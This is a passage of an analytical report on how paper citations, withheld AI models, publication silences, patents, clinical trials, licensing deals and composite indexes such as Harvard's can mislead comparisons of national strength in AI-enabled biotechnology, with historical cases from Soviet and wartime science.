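Researchers everywhere tend to cite work from their own country, which raises the citation counts of countries where the habit is strongest. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) measured this "home bias" in *Paper tiger?*, using 202 million citations to 3.75 million articles published from 2000 to 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals across 20 fields of science.

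A country that publishes a lot will cite itself a lot even if its researchers have no bias. The study therefore compares the share of a country's citations that come from home with the country's share of the world's papers:

home bias = share of citations from home − share of world papers

Chinese papers get 57.2% of their citations from China, and the study's figures imply that China publishes 14.9% of the world's papers. The difference, 42.3 percentage points, is China's home bias. Iran and India follow with 23.2 points each, and the United States has 15.9. China's bias was 28.5 points for papers from 2000 and has risen steadily since, while the bias of other countries has stayed fairly stable.

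Qiu and colleagues then scaled each country's home citations down to the level expected without bias. For China, this means multiplying them by 14.9/57.2, or 0.26. China has 16.9 million citations, about 9.7 million from home and 7.2 million from abroad. The scaling reduces the home citations to about 2.5 million, for an adjusted total of just under 10 million. China falls from second place to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. In citations per paper, it falls from 14th to 20th.

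The adjustment may be too harsh, because it treats all the extra home citations as undeserved. If Chinese laboratories do the best work on a topic, other Chinese researchers working on it should cite them often. The benchmark also uses a country's share of all papers, so specialisation can look like bias. In a topic where China publishes half the papers, about half of the citations to Chinese papers would come from China even if nobody had a bias. Still, China's bias persisted when the researchers controlled for field, distance and language. They also found that, in countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to match the topic of the cited paper.

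Home bias in citations also affects biology, though perhaps less severely. China has a significant home bias in all 20 fields in the study, and the largest of any country in 18 of them. The bias is among the smallest in microbiology and among the largest in chemistry and materials science. The study does not separately measure synthetic biology, which draws on all three.

A rough calculation suggests how much this could change ASPI's results. The adjustment removes about 42% of China's citations and 16% of America's. Suppose it removes the same percentages from every paper, and that doubling the citation threshold for highly cited papers leaves a quarter as many, which is fairly typical. China would then keep about 33% of its highly cited papers and the United States 71%. In Stanford's figures for 2023, China's lead would fall from 8.5 to 1 to about 4 to 1. Home bias could therefore greatly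 exaggerate China's lead in synthetic biology without having created it.

The same adjustment could easily erase smaller leads. In ASPI's 2023 figures for the seven biotechnology fields, it would turn China's slight lead into an American lead of about two to one. The recent changes of leader in genetic engineering and nuclear medicine are therefore weak evidence that China has overtaken the United States in those fields.

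### Grouping papers by their citations and AI content

ASPI's biotechnology fields are not specific to AI, so even a perfect count of synthetic biology papers would not show who is combining AI with biology. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, addresses this by using software to label papers by subject and AI content, and by grouping papers that cite each other.

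*Hot research topics in AI and biology*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), uses ETO's Map of Science, which sorts hundreds of millions of publications into clusters of articles that often cite each other. Because the clusters are based on citations, a protein-design paper can end up in the right one even if its title and abstract contain none of the words an analyst would search for. ETO started with more than 35,000 clusters related to AI or biology and kept those that were relevant to both, had at least 500 new articles in five years, and had a higher proportion of recent work than at least 75% of all clusters. Fifteen remained, on topics such as predicting protein structures, diagnosing disease from images and finding drug candidates.

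CSET used the same map to study how biologists use AI. Working with experts at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a science funder, it chose ten subfields, including neuroscience, cancer research and protein structure prediction. Its software scored papers by subject and predicted which were relevant to AI, and CSET filled gaps with some keyword searches. This identified more than 29,000 papers from 2010 to 2024. CSET then extracted the tasks and methods named in their titles and abstracts. It also found the clusters that contained the papers, and used filters and manual review to narrow these from thousands to about 100.

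The most common tasks were classification, diagnosis and segmentation (marking out regions of an image, such as a tumour). Total counts of AI-and-biology papers therefore include a lot of image analysis. A country could rank near the top because its hospitals publish work on medical scans, even if it has no group that can design a working protein. Analysts can use clusters to separate image analysis from protein research, because research on protein structure prediction uses a lot of AI but little computer vision.

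CSET's study does not rank countries, but ETO (2024) does so for a related category, "AI + computational biology", using English-language articles from 2017 to 2022:

| Country | Articles | Share | Citations per article | Total citations (articles × average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 3,152 | 28% | 18.5 | 58,000 |
| United States | 2,389 | 21% | 39.5 | 94,000 |
| United Kingdom | 747 | 7% | 33.8 | 25,000 |

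China has 32% more articles than the United States, but the United States has 62% more total citations. The shares in the table fit a total of about 11,300 articles, not ETO's overall total of 14,348, of which China's 3,152 would be only 22%. ETO has probably left out roughly a fifth of the articles because it doesn't know where their authors work.

How a study defines the field affects the number of papers it counts as well as how countries rank. CSET found 29,000 papers in ten subfields over fifteen years, while Stanford HAI counted about the same number across the life sciences in 2025 alone.

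Errors made by software that labels papers matter most when the relevant papers are rare. Suppose that 20,000 of a million biology papers use AI, and that a classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will return 18,000 correct papers and 9,800 wrong ones, so about 35% of the results will be wrong. Reviewing clusters of papers manually helps to remove these errors.

Home bias can affect clusters too. ETO notes that articles in a cluster may share a language as well as a topic. If Chinese and American groups working on the same problem mostly cite their compatriots, the map may put their papers in separate clusters, and an analyst who looks at only one cluster will misjudge who leads. New papers are also hard to place until they have some citation links.

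### Whether papers predict technology

ASPI treats highly cited papers as a "leading indicator", an early sign of a country's research strength, aims and possible future capability. It does not claim that its tracker measures current technology. It reasons that research comes before products, and that a country with many influential papers has the people and funding to develop the next generation of technology. ASPI also points out that dividing credit among authors predicts Nobel Prize winners better than other ways of counting. That supports its method of assigning credit, but does not show that the tracker can predict which countries will make better products.

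Research and technology can diverge widely. In the tracker's 2026 update, Iran overtook the United States in biofuels research, although the United States is the world's largest biofuel producer. This does not contradict ASPI's claim, which is about the future, but it would be surprising if Iran's biofuel industry later overtook America's.

A proper test would take the rankings from a period such as 2003–2013, measure each country's technology ten years later, and check whether the papers predicted it better than the assumption that the existing leader would stay ahead. ASPI's data go back far enough to try this, but published tests of this kind are hard to find. The closest evidence is a study in *PLOS ONE*, cited by Patsnap (2018), a company that sells patent data. The study found a correlation of 0.76 between information in a technology's patents and how fast the technology improved, but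 it compared technologies, not countries, and did not test paper counts.

Synthetic biology offers a rough check on ASPI's theory. The United States led research in the field from 2003 to 2013, and SCSP puts the US synthetic biology market in 2023 at $16.35 billion, against $1.05 billion for China. This fits the theory, but one would also expect it of a rich country that already had a large biotechnology industry. The outcome data are also poor. The two market estimates come from different commercial research firms, and SCSP's figures for shares of the world's fermentation capacity, 70% for China and 34% for the United States, add up to more than 100%.

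Papers also differ greatly in how closely they are linked to products. ETO found that patents cite only 6% of articles on AI and computational biology, so most papers in a simple count have no visible link to an invention. ASPI plans to add patents to its tracker, which could help, but the tracker would still miss secret work.

China's rise in synthetic biology should provide a better test. China caught up with the United States in highly cited papers in about 2017, so if research leads technology by ten years, Chinese companies and laboratories should be catching up in products and laboratory results by about 2027.

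## What the published record leaves out

Counts of models and papers include only work published where trackers look. Companies withhold some of their best methods and governments hide weapons research, so the gaps are probably largest where capability is highest or most dangerous.

### Company secrets

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a London drug-discovery company spun off from Google DeepMind, announced a drug-design system called IsoDDE. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as the two companies' 2024 model, AlphaFold 3, at predicting how small molecules fit proteins very different from those in its training data. On a hard set of 334 antibody structures, IsoDDE made high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, a widely used open-source model. The company called these results "a glimpse at a subset"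 of what the system can do, and said its own drug designers use it every day.

DeepMind described its AlphaFold systems in detail in journal articles. DeepMind's drug spin-off, Isomorphic, has published only a 27-page technical report on its IsoDDE system, with little on how it works, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said the company had no plans to reveal more. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who is building open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE a major advance but said outsiders know nothing of the details.

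A list of models can record IsoDDE's name, developer and country, but not its size or training data. ASPI's ranking counts journal and conference papers, so IsoDDE's technical report adds nothing to Britain's score. An analyst who took Boltz-2 for the state of the art would underestimate how good the best antibody predictions are. On one test, IsoDDE made about 20 times as many predictions above a strict quality threshold as Boltz-2, but only 2.3 times as many as AlphaFold 3. The factor of 20 probably exaggerates the gap, because a modest gain in typical accuracy can multiply the number of predictions that pass.

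The missing details matter even more for forecasts. If IsoDDE's gains come mainly from private data, rivals will need deals with drug companies to match it. If they come from better methods, a good university group might match it with public data. Experts outside the company disagree about how much private data mattered. Diego del Alamo, of Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to get drug companies' private structural data, so nobody outside knows how much such data helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his team is still finding large gains in public data.

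In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, NTI's spring review of the field, Teran (2026) expects private data to become more important. Boltz has agreed to train models on Pfizer's data, and neither Isomorphic nor Nabla, another protein-design company, lets outsiders use its latest models. The OpenFold consortium released all its training data, but Teran considers this release atypical. Government work may also become less open, because a November 2025 White House order calls for strict controls on outside collaborators' access to data.

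If Teran is right, the published record will become a worse guide to the best models every year. Progress could even appear to slow because the fastest work has moved inside companies. Nobody knows how many in-house models exist.

### Late papers and unsearched databases

Even work that scientists intend to publish takes time to appear. RFdiffusion was posted as a preprint in December 2022 and published in *Nature* in July 2023. A tracker that covers preprints could have recorded the model seven months before one that relies on journals, as ASPI's does. Preprints can also lag, because developers may use a model for months before writing about it. Epoch AI usually takes the publication date as the release date, so such a model looks newer in its data than it is.

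Publication delays distort a ranking when they differ between countries. If Velmark's researchers post preprints while researchers in a rival country wait for journal publication, Velmark will seem ahead in a fast-moving field even when the two countries are level.

The longest delays come from secrecy. American scientists sent *Physical Review* their papers on the discovery of plutonium in 1941, but the journal did not print them until 1946, after the United States had dropped a plutonium bomb on Japan. APS News (2024) found letters about what could be disclosed, but they do not make clear how the editor, John Tate, decided to publish the papers.

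The international databases also leave out some research published in other languages, because they mostly index journals in English. In ETO's count of English-language articles on AI and computational biology, China had 32% more than the United States. If a fifth of China's articles in the field were in Chinese, its real lead would be 65%. The true share is unknown, but it is probably lower in protein design, where researchers want an international audience, than in farming or industrial fermentation, where the readers are often local.

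Analysts can fill some of this gap by searching national databases, if they have access. The largest for China is CNKI, which holds journals, theses, conference papers and official statistics. In March 2023, CNKI told universities abroad that it would suspend their access to some of these collections, including theses and conference papers, from April 1. Chinese regulators had opened a security review of the company in 2022.

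The restriction had no direct effect on rankings such as ASPI's, which never used CNKI, but it hurt analysts who study particular institutes. A doctoral thesis often describes a laboratory's failed experiments, equipment and division of work, most of which a journal article omits. These details are some of the best public evidence of whether the laboratory can do what its papers describe.

### What outsiders learned about the Soviet programme

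The Soviet biological weapons programme offers a rare chance to compare what analysts inferred from open literature with what insiders later revealed. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. At about the same time, its leaders began a new secret programme based on genetic engineering, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

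Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that the Soviet programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. About 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, which had a civilian cover and whose sites often also made medicines and veterinary products. Censors worked inside the Academy of Sciences, and most scientists knew only their own part of the work.

In April 1984, *The Wall Street Journal* published an attempt by William Kucewicz, an editorial writer, to detect the programme from published Soviet research. He started from émigrés' reports that the Soviet Union was using genetic engineering to make weapons, then found at least three dozen Soviet papers on venoms and other toxins, many linked to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Academy. A consultant who had reviewed the literature told him that it was the visible part of a weapons programme, while a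 Pentagon scientist said it could be read either way. The Harvard biochemist Blout (1984), who did similar research, replied that a recent review cited 180 works from more than 60 laboratories in 12 countries, and that a Soviet journalist could have made the same case against him.

Kucewicz was right about the programme and about Ovchinnikov, who, Smithson writes, had persuaded the leadership to apply biotechnology to weapons. But Blout was right to criticise the method. If laboratories with no link to weapons publish the same kinds of papers, the papers do little to show which country has a weapons programme, and the argument rested mostly on the émigrés' reports. Blout's own inference was no better, because he took open publication as a sign of peaceful intentions, and a secret programme can publish its harmless work and withhold the rest.

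Published papers can be strong evidence of something undisclosed when they would be hard to explain otherwise. Kucewicz cited Zhores Medvedev, an émigré scientist who said in 1976 that a nuclear accident had occurred in the Soviet Union in 1957. Western scientists were sceptical until Medvedev found about 100 Soviet studies that supported the claim. These described radioactive contamination of plants, animals and lakes over an area too large for a deliberate experiment. They were stronger evidence than papers on venom, which many countries studied, because few countries had large contaminated landscapes to study.

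US intelligence agencies also used published papers. In the CIA memorandum *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), several agencies combined these with the programme's estimated age to conclude that limited testing of prototypes might have begun by 1981. They judged Soviet biotechnology to be two to four years behind the West in general, but thought that favoured areas could be much better. They also described plans to switch civilian factories to weapons production within days or weeks. Smithson's later account also describes plants kept ready to start production at short notice. The CIA has released only part of the memorandum, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its content came from papers and how much from spies.

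The memorandum wrongly treated it as proven that "yellow rain", a supposed toxin weapon, had been used in Southeast Asia. Scientists later identified many of the yellow spots as bee droppings. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) rejected that allegation, but it also wrongly rejected the US account of a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The outbreak did come from a leak at a military laboratory, as the US government had said. According to Smithson, the Defense Intelligence Agency had pieced together much of the story by March 1980 from four Soviet informants, the most important a doctor.

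People also provided most of what outsiders now know about the programme's size. Its first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, about 17 years after the new programme began. According to *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001), he described a network of secret laboratories, disguised as a commercial organisation, with several thousand scientists and technicians. Smithson's figure of 30,000 for Biopreparat is far higher, but it may include production and support staff. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992 and gave a much fuller account.

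Defectors' accounts can also be inaccurate or incomplete. US officials concluded that Alibek had exaggerated how much the programme could produce, although the plants' capacity still astonished Western visitors. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance for the highest-level decisions, and that the official records remain secret. In an earlier article, he described the part of the programme run by the defence ministry as larger and more important than Biopreparat, and still unknown in the open literature.

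Koblentz (2009), in *Living Weapons*, considers Western intelligence on the Soviet programme better than its reputation. He also warns that agencies err in both directions; in 2003, for example, they overestimated Iraq's programme. Smithson is harsher, calling the CIA's 1969 judgement that the Soviet military doubted the value of biological weapons "far off the mark". But she also writes that Soviet commanders lost interest in these weapons in the late 1960s, before Ovchinnikov changed their minds. The CIA's estimate may therefore have been roughly right about their attitude in 1969 but out of date by 1972. Counting papers would not have revealed that change, because the decision came before the research.

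### When silence is evidence

A halt in publication can also be evidence. In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that recent foreign journals no longer contained articles on nuclear physics. He had helped discover a new kind of uranium fission two years earlier, so he knew how active the field had been. Flyorov concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to restart Soviet research. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

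Flyorov was right, but he could not tell from the silence how far the Americans had got. Liu's article in China's *Global Times*, *停更学术期刊,让美国原子弹计划露了馅*, credits Soviet spies with obtaining further information. But spies in Britain had reported on plans for a bomb in 1941, before Flyorov wrote his letter.

Some of the silence may also have had other causes. American physicists did not respond in print to the Soviet fission discovery, which some accounts treat as another clue. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, points out that the Soviet Union then had a pact with Nazi Germany, which was reason enough not to reply. American journals were also shrinking in general. TIME reported during the war that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was free of secrecy.

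An analyst therefore has to compare the silence with the number of papers that would normally appear. Suppose a field usually produces 20 papers a year and the war halves publication in every field, so that the analyst should expect 10. If papers appear independently of each other, the chance of seeing none is

e^−10 ≈ 1 in 22,000.

If a field usually produces two papers a year, an analyst should expect one in six months, and the chance of seeing none is e^−1, or 37%. A six-month silence in that field is probably chance, but the same silence in a field that usually publishes far more needs an explanation. Papers are not really independent, since the closure of one laboratory can remove several at once, so complete silence is more common than the formula implies. A single institute's work on a narrow topic in AI and biology will usually be closer to the field with two papers a year.

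A gap in publication that is not due to chance may still be harmless. In 2026, DeepMind broke up the team behind AlphaFold, which had largely done the job it was built for, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. An analyst who tracked only that team's papers might see them stop suddenly and suspect a secret project.

Research groups usually stop publishing for ordinary reasons, such as a grant ending or a professor retiring. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 groups move into secret work and 18 of them stop publishing, while 98 of the other 980 stop for ordinary reasons. Only 18 of the 116 silent groups, or 16%, are then doing secret work. That is well above the original 2% and could justify a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation.

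Flyorov had much better evidence than this, because many leading physicists had stopped publishing on the same subject at about the same time. His story is also famous because he was right. Analysts who made similar inferences and were wrong are much less likely to appear in histories, so we can learn little from his case about how often the method works.

### Would withholding dangerous work make tracking harder?

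Nobody can recall a biological result or model after publication, so the case for withholding one is strongest when it gives direct help with misuse and a few malicious readers could do great damage. In 1939, Leo Szilard urged fellow physicists to keep fission results from Nazi Germany. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked *Nature* and *Science* to omit the methods from two papers on bird flu. The board changed its recommendation a few months later, and both journals published the papers in full.

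Withholding work makes tracking harder. Teran warns that closed models may be harder to misuse but also leave outsiders knowing less about what they can do. Silence also becomes less informative if harmless groups often withhold their work. In the example above, if 588 of the 980 ordinary groups stopped publishing instead of 98, only 3% of the silent groups would be doing secret work, hardly more than the 2% among all groups. A government's hidden weapons programme would then be much harder to identify.

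A withheld model's absence from the published record matters little to biosecurity officials as long as outsiders cannot obtain the model, but access controls can fail. Teran notes reports that people gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement in April 2026, although the company had restricted it to vetted cybersecurity partners. The absence matters more to analysts who compare countries, because a withheld model counts towards its country's capability whether or not anyone else can use it.

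Developers can reduce this loss by withholding only the dangerous details. If the journals had followed the board's first recommendation in 2011, trackers would still have known who did the research, where, and roughly what it achieved. A company could keep a model's weights private but let trusted evaluators test it. Epoch AI similarly removed the information on safeguards from its public database and offers it on request to researchers with a legitimate interest.

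Partial disclosure carries some risk, because just knowing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. That risk may justify complete secrecy, with a confidential report to the government, for the few results that would directly help someone cause mass harm. Such a policy would hide far fewer models and papers from the public than commercial secrecy already does.

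## Patents, clinical trials, drug deals and combined rankings

Companies that publish little research still leave public records when they patent inventions, test drugs on people, raise money or sell rights. Analysts can use these records to track companies that paper counts miss, but most cover drugs in general and few mention AI.

| Record | What it reveals | When it appears | Main distortions |
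| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patent applications | What a company wants to protect, and where | Usually 18 months after the first filing | Subsidies, cheap domestic filings, secrecy |
| Trial registrations | Which drugs are ready for tests on people | Near the start of a trial, but years after discovery | Trials run by foreign firms, differences in rules and costs |
| Licensing deals | What other companies will pay for | Within days of signing, but often years after discovery | Headline values, tiny starting numbers |
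| Investment | Where funders expect growth | Before any results | Targets mistaken for spending |
| Job advertisements | Which skills a company wants | Before the new staff start work | Repeated or unfilled advertisements |

### Patents

*China's Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (Ezell, Ostertag and Barbosu, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, counts biotechnology and drug patents published under the Patent Cooperation Treaty. The treaty lets a company seek protection in many countries through one application. It found 7,431 such patents from the United States in 2025 and 4,595 from China, up from 14 in 2000. But SCSP counts more synthetic biology patents from China (25,099, or 49.1% of the world total) than from the United States (6,524, or 12.8%).

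The narrower field may explain some of this reversal, but the type of filing probably matters more. Filing at home is cheap, and for years many Chinese local governments paid companies and universities to do it. China's patent office told local governments to stop paying for applications in 2021, but SCSP's figures come from a review of 2012–2023, so they include many subsidised filings. The years covered cannot explain the reversal, because China's industry was weaker then than in 2025.

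International applications cost much more, so companies mostly save them for inventions they hope to sell abroad. That makes them a better sign of commercial value, although some Chinese subsidies covered them too. Counting them also leaves out good inventions meant only for China's large home market. Since the treaty system publishes applications before anyone examines them, patent offices will later reject some of the 7,431 and 4,595 applications.

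Secrecy affects patents as well as papers. Citeline's *Enter China*, from a company that sells drug-industry data, reports that some Western firms are delaying patents and data to avoid inspiring Chinese competitors. If many do so, patent counts will understate recent Western work.

### Clinical trials

Four recent counts of clinical trials disagree about who leads:

| Trials counted | Year | United States | China |
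| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All trials in the World Health Organization's registry | 2024 | About 6,000 | More than 7,100 |
| Commercial trials started | 2023 | 23% (all of North America) | 18% |
| Trials of the most innovative drugs | 2025 | 33% | 30% |
| Cancer trials started, by company headquarters | 2024 | 32% | 39% |

The registry figures come from *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025), a paper by the congressional commission on emerging biotechnology (NSCEB). The other figures come from Ezell and colleagues. The registry includes trials that hospital researchers start themselves, which commercial counts leave out. These trials have become more common in China.

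Trials by foreign companies further complicate the comparison. NSCEB reports that multinational firms ran 14.3% of the trials in China in 2024. If that share applies to the 7,100 registered trials, Chinese organisations ran about 6,100, roughly the same as the American total. The American total also includes some foreign-run trials. Some reports are unclear about whether trials are counted by location or by the company's nationality. Ezell and colleagues describe the 30% of innovative-drug trials as taking place in China, but their chart labels it as the share run by Chinese companies.

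Trial numbers also depend on rules and costs. Between 2015 and 2018, China cut the time needed to approve a human trial from 501 days to 87. In 2025, an average phase I trial, the first stage of testing in people, took 6.2 months and cost $3.3 million in China, compared with 13.2 months and $5.8 million in the United States. PitchBook's *The Chinese Biopharma Landscape* (2026) estimates that companies save 12 to 18 months by starting human trials in China. These advantages help Chinese industry, but they would raise the number of trials even if Chinese scientists had become no better at designing drugs.

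### Licensing deals and the twentyfold rise

In an out-licensing deal, one company sells another the right to develop, make or market its drug. Buyers usually see confidential data before they pay, so a deal is better evidence of a drug's quality than a patent application.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports an "almost twentyfold increase" in licensing deals by Chinese firms over the past decade (its web summary drops the "almost") but gives no base year. The base year is probably 2015, because Ezell and colleagues count 5 deals that year and South China Morning Post's *Biomedicine industry trends* gives 94 for 2024, 18.8 times as many. Stanford cites a company blog from July 2025, too early to include a full count for that year. Ezell and colleagues and the South China Morning Post both give 157 deals for 2025, which makes the increase since 2015 31-fold.

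A base of five deals makes the multiple very fragile. If one deal in 2015 had fallen through, the rise to 2024 would have been 23.5-fold, and one extra deal would have made it 15.7-fold. China's share of all deals is a much sturdier measure:

- NSCEB reports that Chinese companies' share of deals worth at least $50 million upfront rose from 5% in 2022 to 42% in the first quarter of 2025.
- Citeline puts the share of all drug licensing deals that involve Chinese drugs at under 5% in 2020 and forecast almost 40% for 2025.
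- Timmerman Report's *Report from China Setting Sight on New Modalities and Global Markets* (2025) cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies that traces 32% of deals for new drug candidates to China.

These figures are based on different definitions, but they all show that China went from a marginal supplier to the source of about a third or more of deals within a few years.

The totals are less consistent. The Financial Express' *China biotech licensing boom to hit record in 2026 as pipeline swells* (2026) counts 186 Chinese deals in 2025, 18% more than the other two sources. Ezell and colleagues value deals in the first quarter of 2026 at $60 billion, while Pharmaceutical Executive's *Why Chinese Biotech Licensing Deals Became Attractive to US Investors* (2026) gives $43 billion for the first five months. A five-month total cannot be smaller than the total for its first three months,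 so the two figures must cover different deals or value them differently.

Headline values are the most misleading numbers of all. They usually add the upfront payment to everything the buyer might pay later if the drug passes its trials, wins approval and sells well. The upfront share varies enormously:

| Buyer and Chinese seller | Upfront payment | Maximum value | Upfront share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
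| Pfizer and 3SBio | $1.25 billion | $6.15 billion | 20% |
| AstraZeneca and CSPC | $1.2 billion | $15 billion | 8% |
| Bristol Myers Squibb and Hengrui | $600 million | About $15 billion | 4% |
| Madrigal and Ribo | $60 million | $4.4 billion | 1.4% |

The total value of Chinese drug deals rose from $2.5 billion in 2015 to $135.7 billion in 2025. If upfront payments made up 10% of the 2025 figure, sellers would be sure of only about $14 billion. Most drugs that enter trials fail, so buyers will never owe a large part of the rest. The average upfront payment in deals between Chinese and Western companies rose from $52 million in 2022 to $172 million in 2026, which is better evidence that buyers now value Chinese drugs more highly.

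Deals could also become more common because Chinese drugs are cheaper, even if they are no better than others. A former drug-company chief executive told Citeline that buyers can find similar molecules in China for less money.

### Investment and job advertisements

Ezell and colleagues report that American companies spent $153 billion on drug and biotechnology research in 2024, and Chinese companies spent about $12 billion. But $100,000 supports one research worker in the United States and 2.3 in China. Adjusting for this difference reduces American spending from about 13 times Chinese spending to 5.5 times. The figures also classify spending by the company's nationality, not by where the work is done.

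Government investment is harder to compare. NSCEB (2026) reports that China's guidance funds, which combine public and private money, peaked in 2021 at around 1,800 funds that together aimed to raise over $1.5 trillion. In its 2025 paper, the commission estimated that the funds had channelled almost $1 trillion into strategic industries over a decade. Both figures include industries other than biotechnology, so neither shows how much China spends on biotechnology.

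Even biotechnology figures may not be comparable. SCSP reports $161 million in US government funding for synthetic biology in 2022 and $12.7 billion in disclosed investment in Chinese synthetic biology companies since 2018. A ratio of the two would compare one year of public research funding with several years of company financing.

Job advertisements can show a company's plans before it has anything to patent or sell. A drug company that wants to design proteins with AI needs people who can do it, and its advertisements often name the software and skills required. SCSP's *The Tech Scorecard Methodology* lists job availability and pay among the possible measures of a country's talent.

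The main problem with counting job advertisements is that one job can produce several. Suppose companies in Velmark repost every unfilled job once a month. Ten jobs that each take a month to fill produce 10 advertisements, but ten jobs that each take three months produce 30. A shortage of skilled people would then look like a hiring boom. Analysts should remove duplicates and check whether companies filled the jobs, for example through professional profiles. They will still miss people whom companies recruit directly from universities.

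### How much of this measures AI

Most of these figures measure drug development in general. BioPharma Dive (2026), a trade news site, reports that licensing deals have historically concentrated on antibody drugs for cancer. Some developers of these drugs may have used AI, but a count of deals does not show which ones did.

Recent AI tools probably played little part in the twentyfold rise, because most drugs that companies licensed by 2024 must have been started without them. The protein-design model RFdiffusion appeared only in December 2022, and a drug usually needs years of laboratory work, and often early trials, before anyone licenses it. Older AI methods may have helped, but faster trial approvals, public investment and the return of scientists trained abroad are better explanations.

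A company that finds a drug with AI normally patents the molecule and has little reason to describe the software. Searching patents for "machine learning" therefore finds new software but misses many of the drugs that AI helped design. CSET's *Biotech* describes clusters of patents linked by citations and similar text. These could help analysts find groups of AI patents, but not AI-designed drugs whose patents never mention AI.

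A few deals are explicitly about AI. In January 2026, the South China Morning Post reported an $888 million partnership in which the French company Servier will use Insilico's AI platform to look for cancer drugs. A deal for access to a platform is better evidence of demand for AI than the sale of a finished molecule, but the $888 million is another headline value, and it equals less than 1% of the value of all Chinese out-licensing deals in 2025.

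The number of deals is small enough to check by hand. An analyst could look up how developers discovered each of the 157 drugs or groups of drugs licensed in 2025, then publish the percentages discovered with AI, discovered without it, and with no information available. The results would still depend on what companies choose to disclose, and some exaggerate their use of AI to attract investors.

### How to build a combined index

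Combined indexes turn many such indicators into one ranking. The compiler chooses the indicators, puts them on a common scale, gives each a weight and adds up the results.

A common way to convert an indicator to a scale from 0 to 100 is

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

If the lowest count of international patents is zero, the United States scores 100 with 7,431 patents and China scores 62 with 4,595. Because the scores are relative, China's would halve if American companies filed twice as many patents next year and Chinese companies filed the same number.

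Weights can decide the winner. Suppose that country A scores 90 for research and 50 for production, while B scores 60 and 85:

| Weights (research/production) | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70/30 | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = **78** | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 85 = **67.5** |
| 40/60 | 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = **66** | 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 85 = **75** |

A wins with the first set of weights and B with the second, although nothing about either country has changed. The two tie when research has a weight of about 54%. Few experts could justify weighting research at 55% rather than 53%, but that choice would change the winner. A good index should therefore show how much its weights can change before the ranking changes.

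### Harvard's biotechnology ranking

Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, a June 2025 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, ranked 25 countries in five technologies. The biotechnology score has nine parts, which the index calls pillars:

| Pillar | Weight | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human capital | 25% | Staff at leading research companies; high-quality papers in five fields |
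| Pharmaceutical production | 20% | Biotechnology, drug and biological-material patents |
| Genetic engineering | 15% | Papers; notable gene-editing milestones |
| Vaccine research | 15% | Papers; COVID-19 vaccines developed or in trials |
| Economic resources | 10% | Public research funding; private funding |
| Agricultural technology | 5% | Genetically modified crops developed or approved |
| Security | 5% | Ability to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats |
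| Global player | 2.5% | Membership of international bodies; treaty violations |
| Regulatory | 2.5% | Ease of approval for gene editing and related research |

As an example, the report calculates the human capital score of an invented country. Its average of 150 papers per field is 0.063 of the highest country's 2,374, and its 10,000 staff are 0.012 of the highest total, 814,408. These two ratios average about 0.038. Dividing by the highest average of any country, 0.93, gives a final pillar score of 0.041, or 4.1 out of 100. The pillar has a weight of 25%, so it adds about one point to the country's biotechnology score. Because the index uses totals rather than figures per person, small countries score low even if their scientists are excellent.

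The United States came first in biotechnology, narrowly ahead of China, and Europe, treated as a single unit, came third. The report shows the scores in a chart rather than a table, but says the two leaders "perform similarly". It describes the United States as strong in security, genetic engineering, vaccines and agriculture, and China as strong in human capital and dominant in pharmaceutical production.

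Despite its name, the production pillar counts patents, not factory output. According to Ezell and colleagues, the United States had 28.6% of the world's pharmaceutical output by value added in 2022, and China had 17.3%. High American drug prices raise the US figure, so China may well make more medicine by volume. Still, replacing the patent count with either value added or international patent applications would give the United States the lead in this pillar, which makes up a fifth of the score.

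None of the nine pillars measures the use of AI in biology. The index ranks AI separately, but adding a country's AI and biotechnology scores would not show whether its biologists use AI, because a country could have excellent chatbot companies and vaccine factories that never work together.

### Why Harvard and the citation counts disagree

Citation counts put China first in most biotechnology fields. For example, MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, reports that China produced 42% of the most-cited papers on genome sequencing in 2023. Harvard used the same kind of data, including ASPI's paper counts, but reached a different ranking.

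Papers are one of two measures in each of three pillars of Harvard's score, and those pillars together carry 55% of the weight. If the two measures count equally, as in the human capital example, papers account for 27.5% of the total. The rest depends on measures such as patents, staff, funding and COVID-19 vaccines.

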